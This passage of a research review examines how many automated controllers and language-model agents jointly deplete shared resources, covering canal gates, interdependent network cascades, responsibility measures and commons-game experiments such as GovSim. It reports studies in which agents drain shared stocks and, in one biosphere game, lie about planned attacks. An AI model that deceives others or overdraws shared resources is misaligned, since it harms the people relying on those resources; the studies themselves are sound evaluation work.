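One controller is stable but slow. Three work better than one, so an operator who added gates gradually would at first see control of the water level improve. With seven, each controller adds 3 centimetres of water and together they add 21, which leaves the level 11 centimetres too high. They then remove too much, and the swings grow until a gate reaches the end of its travel or the canal overflows. A technician who tested any one controller alone would see the error decline steadily, as in the first row.

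The seven controllers are unstable because they act at the same time. If they acted one after another, each with a fresh reading, each would cut the remaining error by 30%, leaving only 8% of the original error. Taking turns would therefore solve the problem if water moved instantly. In a long canal, water takes time to arrive, so a controller may respond to a shortage that its neighbours have already corrected. When all the controllers act on readings that are one step old, the stability condition tightens to $nk < 1$, and the largest stable number of controllers falls from six to three. Delays also contribute to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow along a supply chain.

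The example assumes that each designer ignored the other gates. A competent canal engineer would tune them together, dividing $k$ among them or giving one controller the job. This coordination is much harder when the gates belong to different irrigation districts, especially when one district installs a new controller without telling the others.

### Networks that depend on each other

In a *cascading failure*, each loss puts further parts under stress and makes them fail too. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) gives the best-known mathematical account. Its main example is a power network whose stations need computers for control and a communication network whose computers need electricity. City pumps and power stations can depend on each other in a similar way if the pumps run on electricity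 and the stations need water for cooling.

The model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. Links join the nodes of each network at random, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and while it remains connected to the largest cluster in its own network. The cascade proceeds as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
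2. The losses break A into pieces, and every node outside its largest cluster stops working.
3. The partners of those nodes in B stop too, which breaks up B.
4. Nodes outside B's largest cluster stop, and so do their partners in A. The process repeats until a round causes no further losses.

If nodes have four links on average and 40% of the nodes in network A fail at the start, a network with no partner would settle with 53% of its nodes working. In the coupled pair, Buldyrev and colleagues' equations imply that the working share falls to 53% after the first stage, then to 43%, 39%, 36%, 34%, 33%, 31%, 30%, 28%, 27%, 25%, 22%, 18%, 11% and 0. The losses are smallest around the seventh stage, when an operator might think the cascade was ending.

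A single random network whose nodes average $a$ links breaks into small fragments when the share of nodes surviving the initial failure drops below $1/a$. For two fully dependent networks, the threshold is $2.4554/a$. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it fragments, but the pair can lose only 39%. As the initial damage approaches the threshold, the single network's largest cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working at the threshold and loses all of them just beyond it.

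Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, explain the slow stretch in the middle of a cascade. At the threshold, each failed node brings down one more on average, so the number of new failures drifts up or down by chance and the cascade may die out. If it doesn't, the accumulated damage weakens the networks until each failure brings down more than one other on average, and collapse follows quickly. The slow stretch grows with the cube root of the network's size, so networks a thousand times larger would give about ten times as many stages of warning. The chance of collapse depends on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by the network's size. Doubling the initial failures therefore affects that chance as much as making the network eight times smaller.

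Well-connected hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they offer less protection when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node does. A water utility might have a similar weakness if its largest pumping station relied on a single remote data link.

Members of the same group gave the main reply to this result. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, point out that in practice many nodes depend on nothing in the other network. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, give the example of servers with emergency power. When few nodes depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual. The table compares how much of network A still works in each case, again with four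 links per node.

| Nodes lost at the start | No dependence | 10% of nodes in each network dependent | All nodes dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 53% | 0 |
| 60% | 26% | 26% | 0 |
| 74% | 2% | 2% | 0 |

Failures still pass back and forth at 10% dependence, but they add too little damage to appear in the table. In the simplest case that Parshani and colleagues solve, every node in B depends on A, and the collapse becomes sudden once more than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B. A backup generator or fallback schedule therefore protects more than its own pump, because it also lowers the share of dependent nodes.

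This reply assumes random links, but pipes and canals mostly join neighbouring places. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) repeats the analysis for nodes on a square grid and finds that any dependence at all makes the collapse abrupt. Two fully dependent grids collapse after losing about 17% of their nodes, while a single grid collapses after losing about 41%. A real water system has features of both models, because its pipes run between neighbours but its software may depend on a distant data centre.

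A more serious problem is that failures in water systems may not follow the rules of either model. In these models, a node either works or fails, and every cluster except the largest is treated as useless. But a village cut off from the main pipeline can live off its own well and tank for days. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that models based only on the pattern of connections can mislead, because failures also spread through the way operators run the equipment. The thresholds are therefore poor predictions for any actual city. The more useful result is that the same initial damage can lead to minor or total failure depending on links between networks, which the networks' owners may not have mapped. Automation can add such links. If many operators use the same few cloud and model providers, one outage could stop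 nodes in several networks before any cascade begins.

### Linked regime shifts

Ecosystems can also pass damage to one another. A *regime shift* is a large, lasting change in an ecosystem that is hard to reverse, such as a clear lake turning turbid. *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales* (Rocha, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) examined whether one shift can make another more likely. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Contagious collapses* (2018) explains the method. The researchers used a database of 30 types of regime shift, with a diagram of causes and effects for each type, based on a review of more than 1,000 scientific papers. They turned the diagrams into networks and looked for three kinds of connection between each pair of shifts.

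In a domino effect, one shift changes something that is a cause of another. For example, nutrient pollution can deplete oxygen in coastal water, which can make nearby coral reefs more vulnerable to warming. In a hidden feedback, two shifts affect each other through a loop that appears only when their diagrams are combined, so a study of either shift alone would miss it. In driver sharing, the ecological counterpart of correlated action, one outside cause such as climate change acts on both shifts, which may happen together without influencing each other.

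At least one plausible domino effect or hidden feedback connected 45% of the pairs of regime shifts. About 35% had only shared drivers. These percentages count possible connections, and a causal step was included if even one paper had some evidence for it. They don't measure the probability that one shift will set off another, or the strength or speed of the effect. The connections behind the 45% are useful as a list to investigate.

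Automated farming would most likely affect the systems in these diagrams through water and nutrients. *Regime Shifts in the Anthropocene* identifies food production and climate change as key drivers that could synchronise the risk of regime shifts across many systems. In a hypothetical example, fertiliser software leads farms across a whole catchment to apply nitrogen just before the same storm, and the runoff could push a lake and the coast downstream towards a shift at the same time. Rocha and colleagues studied the ecological connections and did not examine software.

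### Why causes are hard to trace

The usual test of whether a system caused such an event is to imagine that system absent and see whether the harm would still have happened. A system is *pivotal* if its absence alone would have prevented the harm.

In the earlier worked example, five users who took 22 each, or 110 in total, exhausted a stock with a maximum sustainable yield of 100. Four users could have drawn on it indefinitely, so each of the five was pivotal, because any one of them could have saved the stock by leaving early enough. If ten users take 15 each, the total is 150. Removing any one of them still leaves 135, which exhausts the stock, so no single user is pivotal. At least four would have to stop to make the stock safe.

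Under this test, every user is therefore responsible for an overdraft of 10, but none is responsible for an overdraft of 50, because in the second case removing any one of the ten users would not have prevented the collapse. A court or regulator that required proof of individual causation would find against everyone in the first group and no one in the second, although the second group did more damage.

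Auditors face the same difficulty. If they tested each system alone, all fifteen users would pass. If they instead simulated the whole group and removed one system at a time, they would flag all five users in the first case, even though only one needs to stop, and clear all ten in the second.

The canal controllers show the same pattern. Removing any one of seven controllers makes the water level stable, but removing one of eight leaves seven, and the swings still grow. Among the 1,000 correlated irrigators, removing one lowers the standard deviation of total demand from 317.6 to 317.3.

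Other measures divide responsibility among the users. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, is based on every possible order in which the users could arrive. Each user's share of responsibility is the fraction of those orders in which that user's arrival tips the group into harm. Among the five users, the last to arrive takes the total over 100. Each is last in a fifth of the orders, so each receives a fifth of the responsibility. Among the ten, the seventh to arrive takes the total to 105. Each is seventh in a tenth of the orders, so each receives a tenth. The Shapley value therefore assigns responsibility to the ten users, whereas the test of removing one user assigns them none.

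The Shapley value divides responsibility equally among identical users, so it is more informative when users differ. Suppose that one large farm takes 60 and four small ones take 15 each, for a total of 120. Only the large farm is pivotal, since removing one small farm still leaves 105. The Shapley value gives the large farm 40% of the responsibility and each small farm 15%. The large farm's share is somewhat smaller than the 50% it would get in a division by volume, and much smaller than under the test of removing one user, which assigns it all the responsibility.

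The shares also depend on how we define harm and measure responsibility, and no calculation can decide which choice is fair. If the harm is collapse, each user in the group of five has a 20% share and each in the group of ten has 10%, which makes the members of the more destructive group look less responsible. If the harm is the amount withdrawn beyond the yield, each of the five accounts for 2 units and each of the ten for 5. Another measure divides 1 by one plus the smallest number of other users who would have to stop before this one became pivotal. It gives each of the five full responsibility and each of the ten a quarter, because three others would have to stop first.

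A Shapley calculation also requires the outcome for every possible combination of users. Ten users have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, though random samples can give a good estimate. Working out how the remaining users would have behaved is harder. The users here have fixed demands, but optimisers like those in Levhari and Mirman's fishery would take part of whatever an absent user left behind. Removing one user might therefore achieve little, even when the overdraft was small.

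*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists responsibility and legal liability for harms that no single system caused as problems that still need work. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components. That definition is too pessimistic for the examples here. Anyone who knew the yield and all ten withdrawals could have predicted the collapse by comparing the total withdrawals with the yield.

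## Experiments with language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language-model agents treat a shared stock by having them draw on a simulated one, round after round.

### GovSim and its doubling lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, the program reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit:

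$$S_{t+1} = \min\bigl(100,\; 2(S_t - W_t)\bigr)$$

A run lasts twelve months but ends early if the stock falls below 5, because the stock then collapses permanently. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds deciding how many sheep to put on a shared pasture and the other with factory owners deciding how much to pollute a river.

The agents can take half the stock every month without shrinking it, so from a full lake each can catch 10 tons indefinitely. If each catches 11 tons instead, the lake holds 90 tons at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, which is less than the 55 tons the agents then try to take. In the theory section's worked example, the same 10% excess took forty rounds to empty a slower-growing stock. The speed of a collapse in GovSim therefore depends heavily on the growth rule.

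Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each scenario.

| Model | Runs that lasted all twelve months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Four of the eight models in the last row emptied the stock in the first month of every run. Their agents took an average of 20 units each, as if the task were to divide up the whole lake instead of its growth. In a separate test without a group, the researchers asked models to choose a catch, and even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Scores on this test correlated strongly with survival in the group game ($R^2 = 0.92$). Much of the failure therefore seems to come from misunderstanding the stock, which would be a problem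 even for an agent with no competitors.

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models that survived most often, overuse rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on limits at or below the sustainable level.

The researchers also tried *universalization*, the practice of judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival time rose by four months. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to work out, so some of the improvement may have come from giving them that number.

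Agreements also broke down easily. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. The models from the original fishery had the same outcomes as before, whether they had sustained the lake or failed. Among newer models, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month but lasted the full year when given the universalization sentence.

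### Scarcity without communication

GovSim's lake can always feed its five users if they limit how much they take. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how scarce the resource was and did not let the agents communicate. In their experiment, four copies of the same model each managed the electricity of one user, who had surplus energy by day and too little at night.

Each user needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, of which the agent can switch off up to 3. The user also has 7.25 kWh to spare each day, which the agent can store in a private battery or add to the shared reserve. An agent that stores all of it in the battery is still short 2.75 kWh on a typical night, so the four agents together are short 11 kWh. They can request this energy from the reserve, and the grid supplies anything still missing at a higher cost.

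The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and regrows by the logistic rule from the theory section. It starts at 30 kWh, the level at which it regrows fastest. The researchers changed only the growth rate across the four main conditions, which set the maximum sustainable yield at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round and therefore the demand ratio at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2.

Each agent was prompted to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted. It was also warned that heavy use of the reserve would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but it was not asked to conserve or cooperate. Each agent received the reserve level and the expected inflow, but not the other agents' withdrawals, and was not told that the run would end after 24 rounds.

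The main measure was the *reserve gap*, the average fraction by which the reserve ended each night below its most productive level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The first three rows of the table are averages over ten runs, and the last three are calculated benchmarks.

| | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
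|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Planner for the whole group, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested users under open access, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested users under open access, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve productive when demand was at or below the maximum sustainable yield and depleted it when demand was higher. For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0.

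The damage came late in the runs. The average reserve first fell below its most productive level between rounds 8 and 12 at a ratio of 1.1, depending on the model, and between rounds 5 and 7 at 1.2. In 29 of the 30 runs at 1.2, the reserve ended up practically empty, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. More than 93% of the expensive grid energy came in the second half of the run. A test that stopped after twelve rounds would have missed nearly all the loss of service.

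Two further checks used the same ratio of 1.2. With a faster-growing reserve and higher demand, the gaps were larger, at 0.63 to 0.72. Allowing the models more reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not clearly change the gaps for the other two models.

### Why the depletion was avoidable

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion avoidable because, in their calculation, a planner who chooses one policy for all four users avoids it with the same available actions and the same reserve. Self-interested users also avoid it if they are patient enough.

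At a ratio of 1.2, the group needs 11 kWh a night and the reserve can replace about 9. The reserve would last if each agent cut its flexible demand by roughly half a kilowatt-hour a night. The group would give up about 45 kWh over the whole run.

Once the Grok agents had drained their reserve, it stopped replenishing, and they were short by 11 kWh a night for about ten nights, or 110 kWh in all. They took only 28 kWh from the grid during the whole run, so they must have covered most of the shortage by switching off flexible demand. These cuts were much larger than the ones that would have preserved the reserve, but the agents made them only after it was empty.

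The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, because their gaps resemble those of self-interested users with a low discount factor. A simpler explanation fits Grok equally well, in which each agent ignores the reserve, stores its whole daytime surplus and requests everything it still needs each night. Four such agents would request an average of 1.11 times the maximum sustainable yield over the first twelve rounds, exactly as the Grok agents did. At a ratio of 1.2, the experiment's equations give a gap of about 0.58 for this rule, which matches both Grok and the benchmark with a discount factor of 0.90.

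The experiment therefore can't distinguish an impatient planner from an agent that doesn't plan at all. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. An engineer would need to tell the two kinds of agent apart, because raising the discount factor might correct an impatient planner but wouldn't help a controller whose decisions don't depend on the stock.

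The threshold is unsurprising, because agents that simply met their own demand every night would preserve the reserve at ratios up to 1 and drain it above 1, much like the systems with fixed withdrawals in the theory section. The more informative result is that agents which could see the reserve falling, and had been warned about the consequences, mostly failed to adjust in time.

### Larger groups

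Basins can have hundreds of users, and calling a language model for each of them in every round is expensive. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had models write each strategy once, first in words and then as code that played the game with no further calls to the model. They collected 9,216 strategies for three games from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the user.

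In each of the commons game's 20 rounds, users choose either restrained extraction or intensive extraction, which takes twice as much. The stock recovers fully if everyone is restrained. If everyone extracts intensively from a full stock, it disappears permanently in one round.

The researchers tested groups of up to 256. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. After 2,000 generations of copying, the total benefit was 91% when users played in groups of 4 and 15% in groups of 64, on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%). The share of users with group-minded strategies was 56% in the small groups and 19% in the large ones.

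The game's equations help explain the difference. If one user always extracts intensively while everyone else is restrained, in a group of 4 it depletes the stock it relies on and gains only about 15% over the 20 rounds. In a group of 64, its effect on the stock is tiny and it gains about 97%. Willis and colleagues also point out that some small groups consist entirely of group-minded users by chance, and these groups can do well enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are group-minded, this happens in one in 16 groups of 4, but practically never in groups of 64.

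When every strategy was group-minded, Claude's and GPT's strategies achieved high benefits at every group size, while Gemini's reached only 50% in groups of 64. The poor results after copying depend on the assumption that users switch to whichever strategy earned others more. Farmers compare yields and bills with their neighbours, but they also keep equipment they have already paid for because of switching costs, which the simulation leaves out.

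### Wording and false information

Small changes in a prompt can determine whether a stock survives. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house whose residents must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Of eleven models they tried in both versions, three sustained the fishery in every run and eight kept the house livable in every run. The agents in the house sometimes proposed taking turns, which they never did as fishermen. The researchers suggest that the models had picked up human habits of sharing chores.

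How agents' relations with one another are described also affects how sustainably they use a shared resource. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how favourably they regarded one another, how far they trusted one another, or how they responded to one another's proposals, without changing the rules of the game. They compared entirely positive relations with entirely negative ones in twelve cases, using groups of three agents and four models. Positive relations clearly improved a combined sustainability score in ten of the twelve.

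Telling agents that they had positive relations did not reliably improve results compared with not mentioning relations. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 barely changed, LLaMA-3.3-70B often improved substantially, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B improved in some arrangements and got worse in others. Even telling the agents that their relations were neutral changed the results. A developer who reworded a prompt after testing it therefore could not assume that the test still applied.

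Agents can also hold false beliefs about the shared resource itself. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitive game in which agents manage industry and military forces while sharing a biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The agents believe that green production regenerates it, but green production only slows its decline. Agents can attack their neighbours, and in some versions they announce their next attack and may lie about it.

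Agents that could see their neighbours' status attacked more often, but more of the biosphere survived. Announcing attacks reduced the risk of extinction, although some agents lied without permission. Telling agents the current level of the biosphere reduced both depletion and lying. These comparisons concern what the agents could see and announce, so they do not isolate the effect of the false belief.

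An irrigation planner could make a similar mistake by assuming that an aquifer recharges faster than it does. Regular readings of the water table would expose the error. In Amir and Nannerup's fishery model, by contrast, seeing the stock made matters worse, but the users there already understood the stock perfectly. The agents in the energy experiment had accurate readings of the reserve and drained it anyway. Live data on a shared stock can correct a controller's wrong model, but it doesn't give the controller a reason to limit its use.

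### Agents that write their own rules

Ostrom found that real communities can protect a resource by making and enforcing rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents this power in a modified GovSim fishery. In each round the five agents could propose laws written as short programs. A law could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between members or remove a member from the group. Software checked each proposal and showed its predicted effects before the agents voted. Laws that won a majority took effect automatically in later rounds.

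Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the group, and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. The lake's sustainable yield stayed at 50 in one condition and declined to 32.5 or 28 in the others. The demand ratio, which is the group's need divided by the sustainable yield, therefore ended at 0.7, 1.08 or 1.25. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, giving 40 runs per cell of the table.

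| Final sustainable yield | Full-length runs in which nobody starved, without laws | The same, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.21$). Under scarcity, the power to make laws had almost no effect.

A yield of 28 feeds exactly four agents, so removing one member early enough could have saved the rest. Across all three conditions, 17% of the laws the agents proposed had previews that named someone for removal. Only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35% of catch caps. In a separate test, Rehm put versions of one removal law to the vote. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview named nobody.

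Two changes raised the success rate at a yield of 28 from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was extended reasoning, which led agents to propose and pass more removals of members. Every successful run with extended reasoning relied on a smaller group. The other was a shared treasury of 100 units, which agents could distribute only by passing a law. The treasury could cover the final shortfall of 7 units a round for fourteen rounds, and the game lasted twelve. Ten of the eleven successful runs with a treasury kept all five members.

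This suggests that the power to make rules helps water users little when their basic needs exceed supply, unless they also have stored water or accept that some of them must stop drawing water. An experiment with one fishery and five agents can't establish this for real basins, but in both cases a yield smaller than a fixed need can't meet that need.

### Comparison with groups of people

Ostrom and her colleagues found that people in laboratory commons games, too, usually took too much when they couldn't talk to each other. Groups that could talk did considerably better, even when nothing enforced their agreements. Communication also helped the better models in GovSim.

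Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory research showing that people extract more when they are uncertain about the size of the resource and when the participants differ from one another. The four agents in their own experiment were identical and could read the exact level of the reserve, but they still drained it. This reflects poorly on the agents, although they could not communicate, which also makes people perform badly.

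It is still unclear whether language-model agents do worse than people. GovSim and the energy experiment had no human players, and Piatti and colleagues list adding people to GovSim as future work. Comparing results across separate studies is hard because collapse depends heavily on the growth rule, the number of users and the length of the game. Many groups of people would probably also fail to preserve a lake that is exhausted in the fourth month when its users exceed the limit by 10%.

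A fair comparison between AI agents and people would be straightforward. Groups of four people could play the energy experiment's 24 rounds with the same information the agents had, and researchers could calculate their reserve gaps in the same way. The experiment already used the two benchmarks that economists apply to people's choices in commons games, which are the best outcome for the group and the outcome for self-interested users. Until someone runs this test, there isn't enough evidence to claim that AI agents manage shared resources better or worse than people.

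### How far the results apply to real systems

Most of these experiments used older models or small, inexpensive ones, so it is unclear whether stronger models would do better. In GovSim, the models that understood the stock best preserved it longest. Extra reasoning helped Gemini in the energy experiment and Rehm's agents under scarcity, but did not help GPT or Grok. Rehm also cites studies of other social dilemmas in which more capable models cooperated less.

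Identical copies of one model are convenient for an experiment, but users in a basin may buy from different suppliers. Curvo and colleagues mixed models in the fishery. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the lake in every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with two or fewer DeepSeek-V3 agents, none did. GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, before any discussion, and reduced its catch only after the others had talked to it. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents survived the year, but four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent did not. Tests of identical copies may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when one user changes supplier.

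The agents also had more freedom than a well-designed controller would have. They chose how much to withdraw, limited only by the available stock and, in the energy experiment, by each user's remaining need. A cap like the one on Liu and colleagues' irrigation agent would prevent an agent from taking a fifth of the lake in the first month, but not the slower depletion in the energy experiment, where each agent requested only what its user needed.

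The simulated stocks are closer to fisheries than to water supplies, because their regrowth depends on how much is left. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that even their energy reserve is an abstraction rather than a model of a physical battery system. The exact gaps and collapse times therefore don't transfer to a river or an aquifer, although the basic problem of overdrawing does.

The experiments' most serious omission for water, food and ecosystems is the lack of links between natural resources. When the shared reserve runs out, the grid supplies whatever is missing, with no effect on the grid itself. An agent in a single-stock game can't cause a chain of effects like the one in the hypothetical basin, where the city turned to its wells because the river was low. The experiments therefore provide evidence about joint depletion but almost none about how a shortage spreads from one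 resource to another.

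## Simulations of water networks and food supply chains

The agents in those experiments shared an abstract stock. Engineers have also simulated systems closer to real infrastructure, with valves, dams, pipes and order books. They can run the same controllers on the same network many times, changing only the timing of the controllers' actions, what they observe or what they are rewarded for. This helps separate the effect of the connections from the quality of each controller.

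### Four valves on one treatment plant

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example in which four controllers learned to draw water from one simulated treatment plant. They were trained with *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several controllers learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. Each controller served one sector, such as industry or agriculture, and opened or closed a valve at every step. It observed the plant's water level and the amount it had delivered so far.

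The plant started with 0.5 units of water and gained a fixed amount per step. Each open valve drew 0.025 units per step, so four drew 0.1. A run lasted up to 1,000 steps but ended early if the plant ran dry. At the smallest refill, 0.03 units per step, four open valves would empty the plant in eight steps. For the water to last the whole run, the valves would have to stay closed about 70% of the time.

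Each controller's reward was

$$R_i = r_i + \alpha \sum_{j} r_j$$

where $r_i$ depends on the water that controller $i$ delivers and the sum covers the controllers connected to it. At $\alpha = 0$ a controller gains only from its own deliveries, and at $\alpha = 1$ it gains as much from its neighbours'.

The researchers compared seven training methods by measuring restraint, the share of time a valve stayed closed. At $\alpha = 0$, most of the methods without communication produced very little restraint at any refill rate. At the smallest refill, this would empty the plant within a few steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$, restraint increased as water became scarcer, but it dropped again at the smallest refill under three of the four methods without communication.

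Under the other three methods, the controllers also learned to send one another messages. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and low refill rates, they kept their valves open more often than controllers without messages did. Pretorius and colleagues suggest that the messaging controllers may have coordinated well enough to use the plant closer to its limit. Restraint alone can't confirm this, because controllers that were overusing the plant would also have kept their valves open more often.

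A further test mixed restrained and greedy controllers to see whether any would gain by switching type. At $\alpha = 0.1$, controllers could still gain by being greedy in some mixtures under six of the seven methods. The exception was NeurComm, one of the methods with messages. When rewards were purely selfish, restraint by all controllers was no longer a stable and optimal outcome under NeurComm, so its success depended on the reward as well as the messages.

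The test counted a controller as cooperative if its valve was closed more than 35% of the time. At the test's refill rate of 0.055, four valves closed exactly 35% of the time would still empty the plant in 50 steps, so the results are better evidence about incentives than about depletion.

The study's comparison of algorithms is now mainly of historical interest, but its result about rewards is still relevant because somebody has to choose $\alpha$. One utility that owned all four valves could easily set $\alpha$ above zero, but four companies with their own customers would have little reason to.

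### Reservoirs on one river

Harm on a river mostly travels downstream, whereas users of a treatment plant can all harm one another. In a hypothetical case, an upper dam receives 100 units of water a year and earns 3 per unit released in winter and 2 per unit released in summer. Farms below a second dam can use up to 60 units in summer, each worth 4, but the second dam can store only 20 units from winter for summer use.

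| | Each dam optimises alone | The dams optimise together |
|---|---|---|
| Upper dam's winter release | 100 | 60 |
| Upper dam's summer release | 0 | 40 |
| Power revenue | 300 | 260 |
| Water for the farms in summer | 20 | 60 |
| Value to the farms | 80 | 240 |
| Total | 380 | 500 |

Optimising the two dams separately loses 24% of the possible total. Better software at the lower dam would recover none of this, because that dam already stores all it can. Its operator also can't threaten to retaliate, as the users in Cave's fishery could, because nothing it does affects the upper dam. It could pay for summer releases, and any payment between 40 and 160 would leave both sides better off. If the lower dam could store 60 units, there would be no loss. The loss from separate operation therefore has to be calculated for each basin.

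In *MARLIN*, Fu, Lin and Xiong (2026) trained reservoir controllers to coordinate without a central operator. During training, the learning algorithm can use information about the whole network. In operation, each controller receives its own reservoir's water level, flows, weather and demand, along with a weather forecast and slightly delayed readings from the reservoirs directly above and below it.

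The design has four objectives. Safety falls whenever a reservoir rises above its safe level, with a heavier penalty where more people are at risk. Supply is the share of local demand that the release covers. Ecology is the network's total release as a share of the minimum flow that ecosystems need, and efficiency is the operating cost of releasing water. The formula for each controller's reward adds terms for safety, supply and ecology but has none for efficiency. Fu and colleagues give no numerical weights, so it isn't clear how much habitat a controller would give up to meet demand. Because the ecology objective adds up releases across the whole network, a large release on one river could offset a dry bed on another in the score.

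The training also uses three rules based on how starlings flock. Alignment penalises a reservoir for releasing much more or less than its neighbours, while separation penalises releases that are too similar. Cohesion penalises the reservoirs in an ecological region if their combined releases miss the flow target. Because alignment and separation conflict, a language model sets their weights based on weather alerts and official notices. In one example, alignment has a weight of 0.6 and separation 0.1 in the dry season, changing to 0.2 and 0.6 as a storm approaches.

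The separation rule is meant to guard against correlated actions, such as many dams releasing water before the same storm. The language model partly undermines that protection, because if it misreads one alert, it could change the behaviour of every reservoir at once.

Fu and colleagues trained a version without the language model on records from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on 2024 data, using a simulation of 25 reservoirs in California's Central Valley. It scored 78.9%, compared with 59.8% to 64.2% for three other multi-agent methods. With 15% measurement noise it kept 91% of its performance, while a central planner kept 43%. It took 0.18 seconds to make decisions for 1,000 reservoirs, compared with 50 seconds for the central planner. This speed advantage matters little for 25 reservoirs whose operators change releases every few hours.

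These results don't show how much worse dams perform when they are optimised separately, because the three competing methods also use shared information during training and the comparison includes no dams trained independently. The claims for the full system also need more checking. In a simulated year on three western river systems, it met 94.3% of demand in a drought-stricken region, compared with 67.8% for the baseline. But one of the seven events in that year was a Texas winter storm, and none of the three river systems is in Texas. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that few water managers or hydrologists have evaluated the system.

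### Sprinklers that start together

*Potential of smart irrigation controllers for demand-side management of water distribution systems* (Lunstad and Sowby, 2025) used a hydraulic model of a real pressurised irrigation network to test a remedy for correlated withdrawals. In the baseline, all the controllers watered on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The alternative moved some of them to Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

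Spreading the watering in this way cut peak demand by 49% and raised the number of points in the network with adequate pressure by 9.5%. Without it, the utility would need expensive new facilities to provide the same service. Dividing demand into two equal groups should cut the peak by about half, so the change in pressure, which depends on the layout of the pipes, is more informative.

The same controllers can therefore cause a peak or reduce it, depending on their default schedule. If a manufacturer shipped every controller set to water on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, it would create the baseline peak. Assigning days by odd and even house numbers would roughly halve that peak, and each garden would still get the same amount of water.

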